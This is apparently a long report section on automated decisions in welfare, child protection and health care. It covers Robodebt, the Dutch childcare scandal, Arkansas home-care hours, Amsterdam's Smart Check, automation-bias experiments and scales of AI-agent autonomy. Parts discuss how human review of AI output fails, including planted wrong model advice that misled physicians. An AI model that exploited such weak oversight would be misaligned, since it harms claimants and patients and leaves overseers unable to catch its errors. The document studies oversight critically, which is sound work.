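Early pilots had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. Many of the rest had moved house or did not understand the letter. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed their annual income figure, but were not warned that the software would then average it. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide.

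Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts by January 2017, but the scheme lasted almost three more years. Members of the appeals tribunal set debts aside because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated but accepted officials' assurances, and reported in 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. The Federal Court did not declare that averaged income was insufficient to establish a debt until November 2019, in the second of two court challenges.

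Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts that others had not yet paid. An initial class action brought A$112 million in compensation. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants. This takes the cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants who choose an individual assessment will start to receive their money in mid-2028, more than eight years after the averaging stopped.

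The main fault was in the policy. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people and did not refer anyone for prosecution, because too little of the evidence was admissible. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, likewise blame a malign bureaucracy and expect automation itself to bring great benefits.

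The scheme's origins are good evidence for their view. During 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version that relied on the tax figures in the same way, so keeping people in the process did not make it lawful. For many years before Robodebt, officials had also unlawfully divided payslips that straddled two benefit fortnights, a practice Carney has lectured on as the "apportionment scandals".

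But the automation also contributed to the harm. The promised savings depended on removing the investigators, and the agency could not have raised so many false debts so quickly if it had had to investigate every case. The software also had ordinary bugs, such as counting the same earnings twice when an employer's name did not match.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and can reclaim it later. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications but did not learn why the model had selected them, so they had nothing to test the suspicion against.

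After that, the authority followed a policy, in place from 2012, of treating parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the fees (NL Times, 2020). It stopped their allowance without giving reasons and made them pay back what they had already received. A family that had received €10,000 and paid €200 too little of its own share could owe the whole €10,000. The authority also treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion.

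Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number of wrongly accused parents in the tens of thousands. A lawyer for some of the families, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the affair. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a part, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned the next month, after a pledge of at least €30,000 for each family, as Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported.

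Some parents appealed, but until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment. Appealing to an independent reviewer does not help much when the reviewer has to apply, or thinks it has to apply, the same harsh rule.

A second inquiry examined how this happened. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, concludes first that wrong choices in designing, carrying out and amending the law laid the basis for much of the misery. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) adds that digitisation and staff cuts had left fewer people to help citizens who struggled with the forms. Parents were therefore more likely to make mistakes at the same time as the penalties became ruinous.

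Some of the harm did not involve the model's scores. A special team of officials stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. The model did affect which families were harmed, and Amnesty has good grounds for calling that selection discriminatory. But with a fair model and the same repayment rule, the authority would still have ruined other families over small errors.

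### Home-care hours in Arkansas

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme that pays for helpers to wash, dress and otherwise look after elderly and disabled people at home. It is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before January 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help to allow. After that, an assessor still interviewed each person, but a formula called Resource Utilization Groups sorted people into categories by their answers, and the category determined their hours.

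The formula applied to about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who fought it, told local radio station KHOZ that about half of them lost hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Justia, 2017), the plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43 percent. Around 100 people went to Legal Aid within a year, and most had lost 20 to 60 percent of their hours. Those cuts are not typical of the programme, because people whose hours rose had no reason to see a lawyer. But Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* notes that the department had released no data on who gained and who lost.

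The director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff also testified in the lawsuits that they did not understand the formula. In 2018 the journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* that the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy, which mostly lowered people's hours. A nurse who had cared for someone with cerebral palsy would probably have noticed the error but no longer had the power to correct it.

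The courts ruled on notice and said little about whether the hours were adequate. In 2016 a federal judge held that the department had not properly told recipients how it had changed its method. In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the formula because the department had not given the public adequate notice of the rule. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula* (2018) reports that the department got an emergency rule approved that week. Griffen held the department in contempt for continuing to use the formula, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt ruling by five votes to two. In 2023 the department paid $460,000 to settle another suit over cuts in ARChoices and agreed to changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

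The Arkansas Department of Human Services had a serious defence. It said the federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. A federal official later wrote that Arkansas could not let nurses use discretion, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette also reported. Under the old system, two people with the same needs could receive different numbers of hours because different nurses had visited them, and neither could easily find out.

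The cuts came partly from a spending decision inside the formula and partly from coding errors. Someone chose how many hours went with each category, and a more generous table would have been just as objective. The state's wish for objectivity explains why it wanted a formula, but not why this one gave so many people less help. Officials who could not explain the formula could not correct either problem.

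### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department knew about the childcare scandal and set out to show that a city could do better. Its system, Smart Check, screened new applications for social assistance and picked out those that needed further investigation, a choice caseworkers had been making. The city hoped to investigate fewer people without missing more errors and fraud.

The model learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets and previous claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up separate contributions from each factor, so officials could see what had raised a score. The city also consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates.

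In testing, the first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. The team reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence so that the model would stop learning an imbalance. The gap shrank, and the city went ahead with a pilot on live applications from April to July 2023. According to the City of Amsterdam's algorithm register, Smart Check labelled each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the result.

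Amsterdam's welfare model erred in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) draws on model versions and pilot data that the city disclosed. The MIT Technology Review article describes a system that was still neither fair nor effective despite the time and money spent on it. The city scrapped it without a court or inquiry having to intervene. Nothing suggests harm on the scale of the other three cases, though any applicant whom the model wrongly flagged risked a needless investigation.

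Several explanations fit these facts. The training data came from investigations that officials had chosen to open, so it left out people nobody had suspected. It also covered people already receiving benefits, while the pilot screened new applicants. A correction that balances errors in one population may not balance them in another. Reweighting for nationality can also upset the balance between men and women, because the same 15 factors feed every score.

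Chance may have contributed as well. If a model's true rate of wrongly flagging honest people were 25 percent for both women and men, a pilot with 100 honest women and 100 honest men would still produce a gap at least as large as 30 against 20 about one time in ten. A three-month pilot in one city may not yield enough cases to distinguish a real reversal from chance, particularly after officials divide them by gender, nationality and age. The reassuring result before the pilot could also have been due to chance.

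Many members of the recipients' council had a more basic objection. They did not want the city to score people for suspicion at all, even if the errors were spread evenly across groups. They thought the city had spent years improving a practice it should not have started. According to an article passage reproduced by Information for Practice, the case for scoring is that it lets services do more with less and recovers money that the public purse is allegedly losing. Which side is right depends partly on how much fraud there is, which better bias testing does not measure.

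Of the four cases, Amsterdam's comes closest to a failure of the automation itself. Its policy was milder than the others and a person checked each flag, but the model still did not perform well enough. The pilot served its purpose by revealing this before a full launch. Australia also ran a pilot in 2015, but launched the full system without properly evaluating it.

However, dropping Smart Check did not make the process fair. The decision went back to caseworkers, and the tool had been trained on their department's past investigations. If those investigations were skewed, the caseworkers' decisions may well still be skewed.

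### What carries over to AI agents

The Royal Commission found that Robodebt's automation followed business rules and could not depart from them, whatever the data showed, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A language-model agent is much less rigid and could read the casual worker's payslips, ask her in plain words whether she had worked all year, and telephone the employer. Compliance officers used to do roughly this, and an agent might do it cheaply enough to cover every file. The strongest argument for agents in benefits work is that they could restore the investigation that the older software removed.

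An agent would not have fixed the policy, though. If instructed to treat averaged income as proof of debt, it would have raised the same debts. The Dutch repayment rule and the Arkansas table of hours would also have caused harm, whatever software applied them.

Agents could also make some faults harder to find. Robodebt used one method on everybody, so a single court declaration discredited every debt based on it, and the government could search its records for people to refund. A language model may misjudge one claimant's payslips and another's household, leaving lawyers no common rule to challenge. Carney imagines a future scheme that is as attractive to politicians as Robodebt but uses a sophisticated language model. He doubts that the safeguards of Robodebt's day would have ended it without a change of government. He thinks later reforms have restored decent ways for individuals to complain,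 but that a new system's workings could still stay secret. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended opening business rules and algorithms to independent experts. For a language model, those experts would also need its instructions and a record of its decisions, because the code alone would explain very little.

The cases only partly support the conclusion that there should have been a human in the loop, which Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, took to be the commission's key message. Dutch officials handled the flagged files, and Australian staff ran the manual version of Robodebt, but they lacked a reason to doubt the result, the time to look into it, or the authority to overrule it.

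## Do professionals catch the machine's mistakes?

A professional who reviews an AI system's output should notice when it is wrong. The Dutch officials who checked flagged applications could hardly do so, because nobody told them why the model had flagged a family. Doctors and social workers usually have more information, such as the patient's notes or the caller's account, but the evidence on how they use it is mixed. In most experiments doctors follow a good deal of wrong advice, while child-protection workers in two American counties have handled a risk score much better.

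Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Someone may act on bad advice, such as treating a disease that blood tests rule out, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they ignore a generally reliable tool after seeing it make a mistake.

### Doctors given wrong advice

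In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and could consult ordinary medical references. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for those given unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The group given flawed recommendations ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group.

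Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the planted errors did no damage there, the loss on the other three cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI. Physicians who would have missed a diagnosis on their own also score lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, because nothing corrects their mistake. The 14-point difference therefore combines automation bias, which is the harm of being misled, with the loss of useful help.

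The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 percent when the suggestion was correct to 19.8 percent when it was wrong, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The loss of correct suggestions can hardly explain these results.

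Citing sources can make physicians less likely to catch a language model's mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 736 answers from 46 physicians, each given first without a language model's help and then with it. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians also judged whether the model's sources supported its answer. When they thought the sources did, they adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent otherwise, but resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent otherwise. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, and the wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been more plausible. Still, a hospital that asks for citations so that doctors can check the model may make its errors more persuasive.

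A different kind of cue did help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light is in effect a second opinion from other models, so it won't help when the models all make the same mistake.

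The damage from automation bias depends on both how often the machine is wrong and how readily people follow it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of software that interprets lung tissue. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and a pathologist did harm by adopting a wrong answer in only 12. A reader who follows half of all wrong outputs would err in 15 percent of cases at the mammogram experiment's error rate of 30 percent, but in about 1 percent at the lung software's rate of 2.3 percent. The low number of harmful readings is good for patients but weak evidence of vigilance, and someone who sees one wrong output in 44 readings gets little practice at spotting them.

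Doctors may also rely on AI less in their ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' referrals to specialists. It compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with the doctors, and the comparison did not look separately at the cases the chatbot got wrong.

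All the experiments with wrong advice used cases that had a right answer. None tested a recommendation that is wrong for a particular patient because it prioritizes survival over time at home. A doctor may find that kind of error harder to catch, since no scan or blood test contradicts it.

### Does skill fade?

Catching an error also requires the skill to do the task unaided, and that skill may fade with disuse. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and used it or not depending on the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each done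 more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after the introduction.

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that Budzyń's team did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly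 affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, that share rose from 31.9 percent before AI to 39.5 percent with it, then fell to 36.3 percent after its removal. The six experienced doctors stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 percent throughout. Their results are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of detection to a 12 percent rise. That range excludes the Polish estimate, which also has a wide margin of error. *Long-term impact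 of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a centre with AI in half its rooms and found that detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years.

On this evidence, experienced doctors' skill at finding polyps probably does not disappear within months. The studies do not show what happens to trainees who never learn to work without the machine. They also concern a visual skill, and a social worker's ability to assess a family may last longer or fade sooner.

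### The Allegheny hotline

When somebody calls the hotline about a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a call worker decides whether to investigate the family. Workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help make this decision since August 2016. In the version that researchers have studied most, one model estimated the probability that the county would place the child in care, and another estimated the probability of a further call about the same child. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of past cases, and showed the highest score for any child in the family. A placement score of 18 or more was labeled "mandatory", but the worker could still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approved.

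For some time after the launch, a fault made the software read some facts in the family's record as zero, so workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared both sets of scores with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls. This accident is unusually valuable evidence because an ethics board would be very unlikely to approve an experiment that showed workers false risk scores for real children.

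The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed ones. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. The outcomes supported their decisions, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated families who should have had the "mandatory" label about as often as those who had it.

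Workers were less good at catching false alarms, the errors that matter for a blameless family. They investigated 66 percent of all families with the "mandatory" label, and still investigated 57 percent of those given it by mistake. Below the top scores, overestimates made little visible difference to their decisions. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, which are themselves only estimates, so the study is a better test of whether workers catch calculation errors than of whether they catch a faulty model.

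*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses corrected data from the county to repeat a 2022 analysis by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues of the workers' effect on racial disparity. If the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high-risk in cases where workers had a choice, it would have investigated 67.9 percent of the Black children and 50.0 percent of the white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers who had the scores investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points.

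Before the county introduced the tool, the gap had been 7.8 points. The workers seem to have kept it roughly the same by not adopting the tool's larger one. The comparison also uses a rule the county never followed, which would have investigated more children of both races. It doesn't establish whether the workers or the tool were more accurate. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers on the first dataset and 2 points less accurate on the corrected one, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither result was reliable.

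Later critics have objected to the data the tool learns from. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes an argument that heavy surveillance of some families, and arbitrary past decisions about them, become embedded in the score. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), researchers led by Marissa Gerchick of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the designers had made value judgments in choices that looked technical. One such choice was to count old contact with jails or mental-health services, which parents cannot erase. When a worker overrides one family's score, any such bias remains in the scores of other families.

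### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies could not show whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this in *Better Together?*, using a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The tool used mostly the family's history with the agency to score each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. For a random half of households, the team could see the score after hearing the allegation. For the rest, the team decided without the score, as before. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

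Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they could see the scores, but children whose scores were visible later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury. This drop of about 0.03 admissions per child, from 0.17, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which just meets the threshold (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills preregistered the six components but not this way of combining them.

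The workers investigated high-scoring children at about the same rate as before, so they did not achieve this by obeying the score. But the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than equivalent children in the control group, which suggests that the workers were choosing better. Teams that had a score mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their meeting notes. Grimon and Mills think that the tool summarised the family's history and so freed the team to concentrate on what was new. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

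The tool may also have reduced needless investigations of Black families. Without it, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. The gap disappeared when the tool was used. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23.

The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed, using assumptions that favoured it. Teams that saw the algorithm's scores still did slightly better at preventing harm to children, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Their advantage was clearer on fairness, because leaving decisions to the algorithm would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families without an evident gain in safety. The algorithm had no information about the allegation,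 however, so an AI agent that could read the caller's account would be harder to outperform.

### Why the hotline workers did better

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the Allegheny workers' success largely to independent information. The workers had the call, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's records, which were correct even while the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. They were allowed to disagree with the tool, since a supervisor could overrule even a "mandatory" label. In Colorado, the workers' training before the trial included examples in which following the score alone would be a mistake, and the teams spent at least 15 minutes on about a quarter of their cases.

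Time and permission to disagree don't fully explain whether professionals catch errors. The physicians in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes per case and could ignore ChatGPT, but the planted errors still misled many of them. They had no separate source of information about the patient, because the model's advice was based on the same written case they were reading. The form of the output probably matters too. A score of 17 comes without reasons, so a worker who wants them has to look at the family, whereas a language model gives a fluent argument for its conclusion. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that displaying the tool's inputs would have helped some workers spot the fault, but might have led others to trust the display and stop checking the records.

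This makes it risky to extend the Allegheny result to AI agents. If an agent listens to the call, searches the records, writes the summary and recommends a decision, the worker may have no independent information unless she repeats some of that work.

### Review in name only

In US health insurance, the dispute is about whether professionals reviewed the cases at all. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, software used by the insurer Cigna. It compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it and sends mismatches to a company doctor for refusal. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this account. It says that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that the reviews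 do not deny anybody care because they take place after treatment.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California that July, alleging that the company let software make decisions that their insurance plans reserved for a doctor. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to go ahead.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care against the advice of patients' doctors, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. The news site STAT reported that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care and that physicians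 make the coverage decisions under Medicare's rules. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law displaced them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceeded to the exchange of evidence.

Both rulings decided only which claims could proceed, not whether the software had made the decisions or whether the refusals were wrong. The Minnesota complaint also alleges an error rate of 90 percent, but this is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the complaint puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2 percent. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with nothing known about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower. But with so few appeals, many wrong refusals may also stand.

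If the allegations are true, both companies involved qualified people who could contribute almost nothing, because those at Cigna lacked time and those at UnitedHealth lacked the freedom to disagree. Both companies would satisfy a rule that only requires a doctor to sign the refusal, though some states have since written stricter rules.

### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that lawmakers have relied on reviewers without evidence that they can do the job. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen emphasise the professional's discretion, but people often use discretion badly. American judges, for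 example, have frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and in doing so have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The other seven demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

Green's second objection is that a reviewer who cannot catch errors does harm. The promise of human oversight makes a bad algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts a tool it would otherwise have had to reject. The reviewer may then take the blame when the tool fails. Allegheny County defended its tool partly by pointing to its workers' discretion.

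Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the evidence is lacking, or the tool violates fundamental rights, the agency could not use it, with or without a reviewer. The agency would then publish the justification, and could start using the tool only after democratic review and approval. Green does not conclude that governments should automate fully or give up algorithms.

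The child-welfare studies weaken Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. He mentions the Allegheny finding as an exception, and the Colorado trial came later. But the studies also support his proposal, because they show that oversight can work under particular conditions and that researchers can test whether it does. A county that bought the same tool but gave each worker only two minutes alone with it could not rely on the Colorado result.

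A harder objection to Green's test concerns what an agency should have to prove. The 46 physicians in the false-reliance study became much more accurate with a language model, although they were poor at rejecting its well-sourced mistakes. They would fail the test if it measured their oversight but pass if it measured the accuracy of their decisions. If the alternative is an unaided professional who makes more errors, refusing the tool until oversight improves will harm some patients. Green could answer that average accuracy doesn't show who is harmed by the new errors, and that an agency that knows its reviewers miss these errors should say so and not present review as a safeguard.

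Proof in advance is also expensive and partly circular, because some of the evidence comes only from using the tool. An agency can test a tool on old files beforehand, but the Colorado study needed 17 months of live cases to measure harm to children. With 4,681 children, the fall in its combined index of harm was barely significant, and the fall in injuries narrowly missed significance. A small county could not run a study that large alone. A rule requiring proof in advance would have to allow limited trials before approval and let agencies use evidence from places with similar staffing and procedures.

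In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price question whether catching errors is the right test, since a person may be there for other reasons, such as to explain a decision, treat the person affected with dignity or slow the process down. A caseworker who never improves on the score might still be worth having when a parent wants to know why the agency has come to their home. Agencies could also check whether parents understood the explanation and whether the caseworker had the power to act on the parents' response.

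The Dutch scandal illustrates a weakness in Green's final safeguard, democratic approval. The harsh treatment of childcare claimants was based on a law passed by parliament. Voters and their representatives may readily approve a tool whose mistakes harm people they already suspect of cheating.

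## How should the level of autonomy be set for a given task?

Professionals catch some of an AI agent's mistakes and miss others, and every review takes time they could have spent on other patients or clients. A hospital or benefits agency therefore must decide which of an agent's actions should wait for a person's approval. Researchers have proposed numbered scales of autonomy to describe the options, and separate criteria for choosing among them.

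### The main scales

Most later scales of autonomy build on one from research on people who work with automated systems, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage separately, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts without involving the person. For air traffic control, the three researchers favoured a good deal of automation in the first two stages if it proved reliable, but they thought that in risky situations the computer should do no more than suggest an action.

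In 2020, Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak proposed five levels of autonomy for medical AI. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary from Harvard, describes the levels as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. A system's level depends on who is responsible for noticing and responding to a medical event, whether a clinician is available as a backup, and how wide a range of patients and settings the system covers. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) uses a related scale from 0 to 4, on which responsibility for the final decision passes from the human to the AI at Level 3.

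The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the codes that US doctors use to bill. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, calls software autonomous if it reaches a clinically meaningful interpretation without a doctor's involvement. At Level I it makes a recommendation that a doctor must accept or reject, at Level II it gives the doctor a chance to stop an action before it happens, and at Level III it acts automatically until a doctor intervenes. These definitions help determine what insurers pay for. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021.

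*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, and a collaborator shares the work with it. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only watch the agent and switch it off.

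In 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US non-profit, published four levels of autonomy for prescribing. They range from a device that displays blood pressure readings to an AI system that starts and adjusts prescriptions without a clinician's oversight.

The table applies these scales to two hypothetical agents for high blood pressure. Agent A recommends a change of dose, which a clinician must approve. Agent B tells the patient to change the dose, and a clinician steps in only if the patient's readings cross a safety limit. Both examples come from PHTI; the other classifications are inferences from the definitions.

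| Scale | What it measures | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 1–10 | How much of each stage the computer does | 4 or 5 for choosing the dose | 7 to 9, depending on when it informs the clinician |
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, 1–5 | Who responds to events, who is the backup, how broad the setting is | Assistive, below 3 | 3 |
| Festor and colleagues, 0–4 | Who makes the final decision | 1 | 3 |
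| AMA billing codes, autonomous I–III | The software's output and its role in care | Autonomous, I | Autonomous, III |
| Feng and colleagues, 1–5 | The user's role | 1, operator | 4, approver |
| PHTI, 1–4 | How much a clinician oversees prescribing | 2, semi-autonomous | 3, supervised autonomy |

Agent A is "autonomous" under the AMA's billing codes even though nothing it recommends takes effect without a clinician. The AMA uses the word to describe how software reaches a conclusion, while the other scales mostly describe what happens next. The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. A Level 2 agent on PHTI's scale waits for approval, whereas a Level 2 system on Festor's changes doses itself while doctors continually check it. A hospital that wrote "Level 2" into a contract without naming the scale could get either kind of system.

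*Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* puts IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease, at the most advanced level, full automation. But Bitterman, Aerts and Mak reserved their Level 5 for a system that could work alone in any medical setting, and IDx-DR does one narrow job. Under the billing codes it would probably be at Level I, since a doctor still has to act on its advice to refer a patient.

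Feng's scale also allows the user to be another AI agent, so an agent at the approver level might have no person approving its actions. Even if the user is a person, the scale doesn't specify whether that should be the clinician or the patient. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what the machine can do, what it can recommend, how far the work proceeds without input and who remains accountable. This is clumsier than a single number, but hospitals would better understand the systems they buy.

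### Criteria for choosing a level

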